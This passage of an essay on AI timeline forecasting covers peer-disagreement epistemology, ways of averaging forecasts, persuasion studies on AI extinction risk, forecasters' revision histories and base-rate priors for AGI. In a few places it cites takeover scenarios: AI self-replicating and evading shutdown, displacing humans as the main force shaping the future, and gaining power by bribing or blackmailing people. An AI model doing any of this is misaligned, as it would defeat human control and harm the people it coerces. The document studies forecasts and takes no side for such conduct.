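Christensen makes a similar point about two doctors who have studied the same patient. One diagnosis is simpler and the other fits the data a little better. The first doctor cares more about simplicity and gives the simpler diagnosis a 65% probability, while his colleague gives it 35%. Their disagreement is harder to see as reasonable if the simpler diagnosis calls for an excruciating treatment. The first doctor can hardly admit that the evidence supports his colleague's estimate just as well as his own and then order the treatment. He should either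 conclude that she has weighed the evidence badly or move towards her view.

Two forecasters can differ in much the same way, one giving more weight to METR's trend and the other to how slowly earlier technologies spread.

Kelly thinks uniqueness is too strict. For a Bayesian, it would make even the slightest departure from a single correct prior irrational, which few Bayesians accept. If one person gives a claim 70% and another gives it slightly less, both may be reasonable, and neither needs to change their estimate. *New argument for uniqueness about evidential support* (2023) objects that permissivists have looked for counterexamples without explaining when evidence permits more than one attitude.

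Christensen points out that even if permissivism is true, two distant opinions may not both lie within the permitted range. If they would fit only at its opposite ends, the distance between them is some evidence that somebody has made a mistake. For Kokotajlo and Erdil both to be reasonable about a software-only singularity on the same evidence, the range would have to stretch from at most 20% to more than 50%.

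People who disagree may instead have different evidence. Two spectators at a finish line can each think a different horse won by a nose, and both are reasonable until they compare notes. Someone inside an AI company may have seen things that outsiders haven't. But each side should then allow that the other's evidence may be better, even if the other side can't share it.

### Whether the two camps are peers

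Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Ord have different training and forecasting records, but that doesn't entitle them to ignore each other. Christensen argues that the opinion of someone slightly less reliable, or with slightly less evidence, still deserves substantial weight.

Elga uses the example of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion, to show a deeper difficulty. To decide whether Beth is her peer on this question, Ann has to set aside her own reasoning about abortion. But she also thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. If Ann sets aside her views on all these subjects, she has too little left to form any definite opinion of Beth's judgment, so she can't use the equal weight view to decide how to respond to their disagreement.

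Disputes over timelines often involve disagreements about related questions. Someone who thinks that benchmarks track real ability and that companies will adopt capable AI quickly has reasons to distrust Narayanan's judgment about AI before any date comes up, and Narayanan has similar reasons to distrust theirs. Forecasting records could provide a neutral way to compare their judgment, but only if both sides agreed on which past forecasts were a good test of it.

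People in such disputes will mostly see those who already agree with them as their peers. Elga accepts this, though he adds that they should still listen to opposing arguments and that his view requires much more deference than most people show. But if forecasters defer mainly to people who share their background beliefs, opinions will converge within each camp while the gap between the camps remains.

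Many disagreements are less tangled. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and definition, which gives them plenty of common ground for judging each other's estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon. If they consider themselves equally good at this, then under the equal weight view both should move from their estimates of 4 and 4.5 months to about 4.25.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

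In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that when experts keep disagreeing, most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. To hold a narrow forecast, a person would have to think their peers were very unlikely to see things more clearly, but Ord says peers do so half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb. Many of the experts have broad distributions themselves.

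Ord warns that this doesn't let people pick whichever credible date they like. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt.

Ord's argument is weaker when applied to people deeply involved in the debate because, by Elga's point about tangled disputes, they may have principled reasons not to regard their opponents as peers. It is stronger for a bystander with no settled views on benchmarks or adoption, who has less reason to favour either camp.

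Ord suggests that averaging the three experts' curves from the 2023 dialogue is a reasonable option. This differs from averaging their medians. Suppose two confident forecasters have lognormal curves with medians of 4 and 24 years, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the natural-log scale. The third column below averages their probabilities. The fourth gives an equally confident forecast with a median of 14 years, halfway between theirs.

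| AGI arrives | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Average of the curves | Halfway median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 64% | under 1% | 32% | 4% |
| In 5 to 10 years | 29% | 7% | 18% | 24% |
| In 10 to 20 years | 6% | 31% | 18% | 44% |
| After 20 years | under 1% | 62% | 31% | 28% |

Averaging the curves keeps both experts' scenarios and gives an 80% interval of about 2 to 40 years. The halfway forecast puts the most probability on a period that neither expert thought most likely, and it nearly rules out AGI arriving in the next five years, which one of them gave a 64% chance.

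The choice between averaging two forecasts and using one with a halfway median matters less when the forecasts are broad. For the earlier pair, with medians of 4 and 12 years and much wider curves, averaging gives a 28% chance of arrival within three years, while a single forecast of the same width with a halfway median gives 23%.

### Shared sources and lost insight

Averaging can count the same opinion more than once, and Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost everyone of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Students had largely adopted their teachers' views, so counting the students adds little to counting the teachers.

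AI forecasters read the same METR reports, and many of them work together. Suppose nine members of one team share the early forecast in the table and one outsider holds the late one. Giving all ten people equal weight yields a 58% chance of AGI within five years, while treating the team as a single source yields 32%.

Shared sources are therefore a good reason to change the weights, but they don't support a narrow forecast. Experts who rely on the same graph can all be wrong in the same way, so the true uncertainty may be greater than the differences between their forecasts suggest.

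Another objection is that averaging dilutes the opinion of whoever is right. It does, but only to a limited extent, because an equal average of two curves gives every outcome at least half the probability that the better forecaster gave it. If AGI arrived within five years, the average would have given that outcome a 32% probability, compared with the early forecaster's 64%. Someone who had trusted only the late forecaster would have given it less than 1%. A reader with independent reasons to trust one expert more can also use unequal weights.

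Averaging could do more harm if the experts did it themselves and published only the result. Christensen allows that knowledge may advance best when researchers have more confidence in their pet hypotheses than the evidence justifies. Readers would also no longer see the separate opinions, and anyone who averaged the published forecasts would count each opinion many times over. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing the figures they reached on their own and adjusting them for other experts' views only when making their own decisions. Their public forecasts would then still differ, even if they gave each other's views full weight in private.

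## Persuasion experiments: what weeks of argument changed

Philosophers disagree about how far people should revise their views when someone equally able disagrees with them. The Forecasting Research Institute measured how far people actually do, first in a large tournament and then in a smaller study in which opponents argued for eight weeks. The tournament covered many threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The second study dealt mainly with the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, which depends partly on how soon powerful AI arrives. The researchers also asked participants about dates.

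### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on various threats to humanity. They worked in teams and went through four stages of deliberation. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to persuade each other of the truth.

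*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups were often much closer on near-term questions. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but both dates were too late.

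Critics thought the tournament was not a fair test of persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the case for AI risk, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb it while also working on many other questions. One participant reported noticing nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another wrote that team discussions had dwindled.

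### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed its next study partly to test these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the method an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, with moderators, to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The study ran in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

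Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organizers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of this second group.

The sceptics first read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history. Everyone then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

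The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

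The arguments accounted for only part of even this small change. Excluding one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. The group's mean fell while its median rose. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI after the release of GPT-4, shortly before the study began. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, which sounds like the effect of an argument. A fifth had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the last gave no reason.

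The study had no control group that followed the news without joining the discussions, which would have helped to separate the effects of the two. It also recruited people for their extreme views. Extreme forecasts tend to move towards the middle when people forecast again, so some convergence could have happened without any discussion.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues organized their results around four possible explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough, or didn't understand each other's arguments.

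At the end of the study, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories of AI risk lack real examples. The concerned participants described these arguments in much the same way. The sceptics could likewise explain why the concerned participants thought making AI safe was difficult and competition would make companies careless.

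Each side left something out when summarising the other's case. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics omitted the first point on the concerned side's list, that *survival* would require many things to go right. On timelines, several sceptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI that could kill everyone, but the concerned side didn't include this among the main points of the sceptics' case. Two concerned participants did mention how long it takes to work AI into the economy.

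Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as a cause of the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because being able to summarize an argument is a fairly low standard of understanding, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, ignorance of the opposing case can't explain much of a 200-fold difference in odds between people who could state that case after weeks of discussing it.

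### Whether events before 2030 could settle it

The two sides might also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon, in which case events would eventually show who was right. Participants therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on 37 questions, all but one about events by 2030.

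For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what probability they would give a catastrophe if it happened. From these answers the researchers worked out what each person should think if it didn't happen. They then calculated how informative the answer would be:

value of information = P(C) × D(*q*₁, *p*) + P(not C) × D(*q*₀, *p*)

Here C is the event, *p* is the person's present probability of a catastrophe, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the probabilities they would have if C did or didn't happen. D measures how far a revised forecast is from the original:

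D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Suppose a woman thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happened, she would raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 28%, and if it didn't, she would lower it to about 16%. Learning whether AI gains this ability by 2030 would give her only about 2% of the information she would get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

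Few of the real questions did better. Among those resolving by 2030, the best question for the median concerned participant scored 2.4%, and the best for the median sceptic scored 1.2%. Each group's best question was about whether people on its own side would change their minds. When each participant could pick their own most informative question, the median scores were 5% for the concerned and 10% for the sceptics.

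The sceptics' answers also had to be small for a mathematical reason. By the martingale property, someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't coherently put more than a 10% chance on ever raising that to 1%.

Of the questions Rosenberg and colleagues examined, the one expected to narrow the gap between the two sides most was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the gap would grow from 22.7 points to about 30 if METR found these abilities, and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. The pair's combined forecast gave a 22% chance that METR would find them, which made the expected gap about 21.5 points, roughly 5% smaller than before.

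So the best crux would narrow this pair's disagreement mainly by reassuring the concerned participant if METR didn't find the abilities. The median sceptic expected to raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR did find them, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that happening.

### What they expected AI to do by 2030

Some of the questions bear more directly on timelines. These are the median probabilities that each group gave to events by 2030:

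| Event | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% |
| AI can assemble a complicated model car from instructions | 20% | 5% |
| Without being asked, AI writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% |
| The computing power needed for a top benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% |

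The sceptics expected slightly more from AI in coding and mathematics than the concerned group did. They expected much less from robots and much less of the self-improvement that the earliest timelines depend on. If this pattern holds more widely, impressive results in coding and mathematics won't help show which group is right, because both expected about the same.

The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture (a simple-looking puzzle about whole numbers), the unsolved Millennium Prize problems and the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list. Participants' views on risk would hardly change if AI solved one of these, by their own forecasts. The median sceptic put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved one and 0.10% if it didn't, while the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried if AI solved one. Such a result might change their timelines far more,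 but participants weren't asked how the study's cruxes would affect their timelines.

People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Most of these forecasts took ten minutes or less. One question, about two AI disasters with the second larger than the first, was asked in both a ten-minute and an hour-long version. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe to 37% if the disasters happened. In the hour-long version, the figure was 17%, lower than the group's starting median. Concerned participants also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several later lowered their forecasts because governments had begun to take notice.

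### Where the dates diverge

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about "powerful AI", which exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, to see whether the groups disagreed about the longer term. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of being developed by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

This agreement doesn't imply agreement about when powerful AI is likely to arrive. Someone whose median is 2035 and someone whose median is 2075 could both give it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100.

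The groups gave very different dates for a later milestone, the year in which AI displaces humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". Under the question's terms, AI would then have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

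The sceptics expected such a long delay after powerful AI partly because self-driving cars had shown how long the last few difficult cases can take. An AI that did 95% of cognitive work might still need people for important tasks. They also thought AI would need physical abilities to control the physical world, and that these would develop more slowly. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive; the median sceptic gave this outcome a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research, and that it wouldn't need robots if it could bribe or blackmail people, or do what it wanted through computers.

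The two groups also disagreed about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics (11%) was below the lowest among the concerned participants (15%). Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how quickly capable AI would change the world, as it was among the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed. But the groups could also disagree widely about when capable AI will arrive, which the 2100 question was too coarse to detect.

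Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed less about a broader range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

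(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%.)

The table narrows the gap between the two sides mostly by including less extreme disasters, although the longer period also contributes. Even before 2100, the concerned group's figure for this wider set of outcomes is only about five times the sceptics', compared with 250 times for existential catastrophe at the start of the study. The table therefore doesn't show that the two sides agree about the danger and disagree only about when it will come.

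### Different starting points

The last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that a forecast requiring many specific events is probably wrong. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity or that humanity would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

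These are different reference classes, and they lead to different priors. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the institute's summary questioned whether this was a general difference in outlook. One said the concerned participants might trust such arguments only when they are about AI, which could be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the other side. The study didn't test how participants reasoned about other subjects, so it can't settle this.

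If the two groups had differed mainly in evidence they could share, eight weeks of argument should have brought them much closer. Different priors would explain the result, but so would stubbornness or group loyalty. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the disagreement comes from worldviews that are hard to put into words and how much from motives that have nothing to do with evidence.

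### An hour with newcomers

Both studies recruited people used to making forecasts, and the second left out anyone undecided. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) studied a more varied audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent 13 minutes presenting the argument from his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

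Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares used the midpoints of these ranges to calculate average changes.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
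|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

People who already knew the arguments changed their forecasts less, which is reasonable if they had already taken those arguments into account. But people who had made up their minds and stopped listening would have given the same answers. The experts' apparent move in the opposite direction comes from two people, too few to show a trend.

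Before the talk, people's estimates were not significantly related to how familiar they were with the subject. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates. Hearing the same hour of argument had created a difference between newcomers and experts, because it persuaded one group more than the other.

Much of the apparent contrast between the one talk and the eight weeks of debate comes from where people started, so it doesn't show that the talk did more. The average audience member started at about 50%, where a rise of 12 points multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The same multiplication would take a sceptic from 0.10% to only 0.16%, and the median sceptic in the eight-week study reached 0.12%.

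The study of the talk had no control group either, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose arguments they were testing. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to report more worry afterwards, even anonymously. No one checked whether the changes lasted.

None of the three studies measured whether arguments about timelines change people's timelines. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to hear the case for early dates, the case for late dates, or neither. They could ask each person for a full probability distribution over the date of one precisely defined milestone before the experiment, right after it, and some months later.

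## Repeated forecasts: who moves, and whether the gap closes

When the same people answer the same question twice, researchers can separate three kinds of change. Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2050. A year later, their dates might have changed in any of these ways:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
| Everyone moves earlier | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 |
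| The spread narrows | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 |
| Ana and Cleo swap places | 2050 | 2040 | 2030 |

If all three people move their forecasts earlier by the same amount, they have responded to the news but disagree as much as before. If Ana and Cleo swap forecasts, anonymous surveys taken before and after would show no change, although each woman's forecast has moved by twenty years.

### The same panel nine months apart

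In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its LEAP panel for the first time. The question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Both times, 264 experts and superforecasters answered, and the institute also compared responses from members of the public.

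| Average rating | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, perhaps because most people follow AI less closely than the panel's experts do.

Individuals moved much more than these averages suggest. Of the participants, 15% raised their rating by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one point, and 74% stayed within one point of their first rating. Participants in this last group could still have changed their minds meaningfully, since one point is nearly three times the original gap between experts and superforecasters.

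By a rough calculation, the group's common shift accounts for at most a fifth of the movement, measured by average squared change. The rest is people moving by different amounts or in opposite directions. If 26% of people moved by more than one point, the average squared change was at least 0.26. With LEAP's usual mix of experts and superforecasters, the average shift was about 0.23, and its square is 0.05.

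Some of that is probably noise. Few people could say exactly how AI compares with agriculture, and many might give a different answer a week later with no news in between. Asking some of the panel again after a week would show how much is noise.

The averages also don't show whether experts now agree more with each other. The share who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, which suggests they may. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half the variation in early LEAP forecasts to disagreement between experts, and repeating their calculation would be a better test of whether that disagreement has shrunk. The question is also about AI's impact, so the answers don't show whether anyone's date for AGI changed.

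### Kokotajlo's record

The best records of date forecasts come from a few people who publish their forecasts often. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for AGI, by which they mean their top-expert milestone.

Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2018 implied a median of around 2070. By November 2020 his median was 2030, and from December 2022 until January 2025 it was 2027. It then moved later in several steps, reaching December 2030 by January 2026.

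Several newspapers reported this as a dramatic retreat. Some compared the most probable year in Kokotajlo's old forecast with a median in a new one, which makes the change look bigger than it was. Others attributed to him the figures on his team's website, which used Lifland's settings by default. Reports that Kokotajlo expects AGI in 2034 are out of date, and 2034 isn't among the medians on that record.

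Kokotajlo's forecast moved earlier again during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. By August, his median was November 2027. Part of that second shift may come from a changed assumption, since Lifland and colleagues decided that their forecasts would from then on assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, they hadn't been clear about whether they were allowing for a deliberate slowdown.

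The August forecasts also show where the three colleagues disagreed:

| Automated Coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They nearly agreed on how soon AGI could arrive, but differed by up to forty years on how long it could take if it didn't come soon.

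Less than three months later, the team jointly forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. That milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, so Lifland's forecast had moved at least two years earlier. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the METR report behind the change implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%.

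### Years or ratios

Whether the gap between two forecasters has closed depends on how one measures it. These are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI. The last column divides the time Lifland expected to wait by the time Kokotajlo expected to wait, treating a bare year as the middle of that year:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years | 4.9 |
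| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years | 4.0 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years | 4.1 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years | 1.9 |
| January 2026 | Dec 2030 | Jan 2035 | 4 years | 1.8 |

By January 2024 the gap had shrunk by almost two-thirds in years, but Lifland still expected to wait four times as long as Kokotajlo.

This pattern can arise when both people interpret the evidence in the same way. Suppose two forecasters have lognormal curves with medians of 4 and 40 years and the width used earlier (a standard deviation of 1.3 on the natural-log scale). They see results that are 19% more probable each time the true wait is halved. Both medians fall by about a third, to 2.6 and 26 years. The gap drops from 36 years to less than 24 only because both medians fell by the same proportion, and the ratio between them is still 10.

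The ratio between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's timelines did fall during 2024 and early 2025, as each moved towards the other while they worked on *AI 2027*. Lifland attributed one of his moves partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, and another to early versions of the team's forecasting model. In February 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his forecast later, mainly because he was convinced by an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. More than a year of work on a shared project seems to have narrowed the gap between two forecasters, which eight weeks of debate in the adversarial collaboration failed to do. But this is one pair, and they chose to work together. As Lifland's remark about the people around him shows, people can also converge for reasons other than good arguments.

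### Erdil and Patel

Erdil, who was not part of that team, has also moved his dates earlier. His median went from about 2063 in the 2023 dialogue to 2045 in the Forethought essay and 2040 in Patel's November account, though the milestones may differ slightly.

In 2023 Erdil's expected wait was ten times Kokotajlo's, and early in 2026 it was four or five times as long. By November Erdil's median was between 13 and 14 years away, while Kokotajlo's team gave top-expert AI a 35–65% chance before 2028, which suggests a median one or two years away. The ratio was therefore back to between 7 and 14, although the gap in years was smaller than ever.

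Between 2023 and early 2026 the two men moved in opposite directions, Kokotajlo later and Erdil earlier. They could have done so without reading the evidence differently, because part of the evidence was that AGI had not arrived. In the example above, 2.3 years without AGI and with no other news would push the expected date back by about three years for the forecaster with a 4-year median, and by less than a year for the one with a 40-year median. If the other news was encouraging and pulled both dates forward, the first forecaster could still end up with a later date than before and the second with an earlier one. A later median therefore does not always mean that someone has become less impressed by AI.

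Patel made the largest quick move of the three. He had once given a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. In 2026, his forecast moved from the better part of a decade away to superintelligence by 2030. He says most of that move happened over three months in which he debated the question with many people and watched AI's progress in mathematics.

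His new forecast is close to the one Kokotajlo held in January. Kokotajlo had changed his own forecast by then, so the two didn't swap positions, and Erdil still gives the latest date of the three.

### The crowd on Metaculus

The pooled forecast on Metaculus covers many more people. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* has been open since 2020. The median forecast was January 2032 in December 2024 and April 2030 two months later. By late October 2025 it was June 2033 (Anthony, 2020), and in July 2026 it was 8 November 2030. The July 2026 forecast for a "weakly general" system was September 2027.

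The crowd's forecast moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's did. They may all have been responding to the same news, or to each other. The series also can't show which users changed their minds, because the number of forecasters rose from 1,437 to about 1,800 between December 2024 and October 2025, and some of the change may come from the newcomers.

Over a longer period, forecasts have clearly moved towards earlier dates. This shift changed what "short" and "long" timelines mean, as Helen Toner pointed out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. A forecaster who had said "fifteen years" all along would have gone from the short camp to the long one.

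### Whether the camps ignore evidence

Unequal starting points explain the forecasters' records better than dogmatism does. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Erdil and Patel have all made large revisions, Kokotajlo and Lifland in both directions, and all four moved earlier during 2026. Each side is commonly accused of having stopped listening to the other, but people who had stopped listening would keep giving the same dates or treat every result as a reason to move further from their opponents. Two people who start far apart and read the news in the same way would revise as these four have, and they could keep much of their disagreement for years.

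The four are not a fair sample, though. People who publish their forecasts every few months are probably more willing than most to admit they have changed their minds. The average expert in LEAP, which is more representative, moved by only a fifth of a point.

### Whether the steps are too small

Forecasters can respond to evidence but not respond enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported in late 2025 that AI had beaten most panelists' near-term expectations on benchmarks, and Todd found that almost everyone's forecasts over the previous 18 months had been too slow. A fifth of a point looks like a small response given how far AI outpaced these forecasts.

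Mowshowitz thinks many of the people who revised their forecasts in November 2026 were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months before METR confirmed it. He also worries that some of them then revised too far.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects only that people are updating too quickly. Tadepalli had largely accepted METR's findings, but they concern the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often grant that AI may automate AI research but doubt that superintelligence will quickly follow, for example because they think AI will still need data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on that point, so they could accept all of it and barely change their timelines. By the same reasoning, benchmark scores may have surprised LEAP's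 experts, and the experts may still have been right to change their view of 2040 only slightly.

The size of a step therefore can't show whether it was too small, but a run of steps in the same direction is better evidence. By the martingale property, people who use their evidence fully can't predict which way their own probabilities will move next. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been one in sixteen.

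That is suggestive but weak evidence, especially because Lifland was one of many people reacting to the same few years of news. If AI happened to surprise everyone in those years, a thousand forecasters with similar runs would be little better evidence than one. The reversals of 2025 and 2026 also look more like overreaction, or sensible responses to mixed news, than like slow catching up.

Three or more rounds of the same question would allow a proper test. Researchers could ask a fixed panel for the probability of one precisely defined milestone by a fixed year, which avoids the drift in medians as time passes. They could then check whether people who raised their probability in one round tended to raise it again in the next. If they did, the first increase was too small. If they tended to lower it instead, the first increase was too large.

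Noise would bias this test. If a panelist carelessly answers 40% instead of 30% in the second round, their forecast seems to rise and then fall back. That looks like overreaction and could hide real under-reaction. Researchers would need the repeat after a week to correct for this, and several years of results so that the finding didn't depend on one run of good or bad news for AI.

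## Scored forecasts: expecting little change or extending the trend

Whether a forecaster has updated enough depends partly on their starting estimate, which depends on the past cases they compare AI with. Some forecasters assume that things will stay roughly as they are until strong evidence shows otherwise. Others extend past trends. Enough AI forecasts can now be scored to show how accurate each approach has been.

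### Seventy years without AGI

The most obvious reference class for AGI is the history of attempts to build it. Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 they had been trying for 70 years. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases like this, where the only evidence is a run of successes or failures. It starts by treating every chance of success from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Under this rule, after *n* failures in a row, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2).

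If each year counts as one attempt, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72. If that year fails too, the chance for the following year is 1/73, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

which leaves 10/81, or about 12%, for AGI within ten years. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did the same calculation from the end of 2020 and got 20% by 2036. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

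Davidson rejects that 20% figure. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success before the first attempt, so someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI even odds of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. He replaces the 50% with a much lower "first-trial probability", which he chooses by looking at reference classes of other technologies. These include ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and technology that transforms work and society. From these he favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

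If the first-trial probability is 1/*X*, then in Davidson's preferred version the chance of success within *m* years, after *n* years of failure, is

*m* / (*X* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *X* is 2. With Davidson's central value of 300, the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is 10/379, or about 3%, compared with 12% under Laplace's rule.

The long run of failures lowers the estimate only slightly here. With *X* at 300, the chance of success within 16 years was 5% in 1956 and still 4% after 64 years of failure. Someone who cites decades of failure as the reason for a much lower figure is relying on a belief that AGI was always likely to take many centuries.

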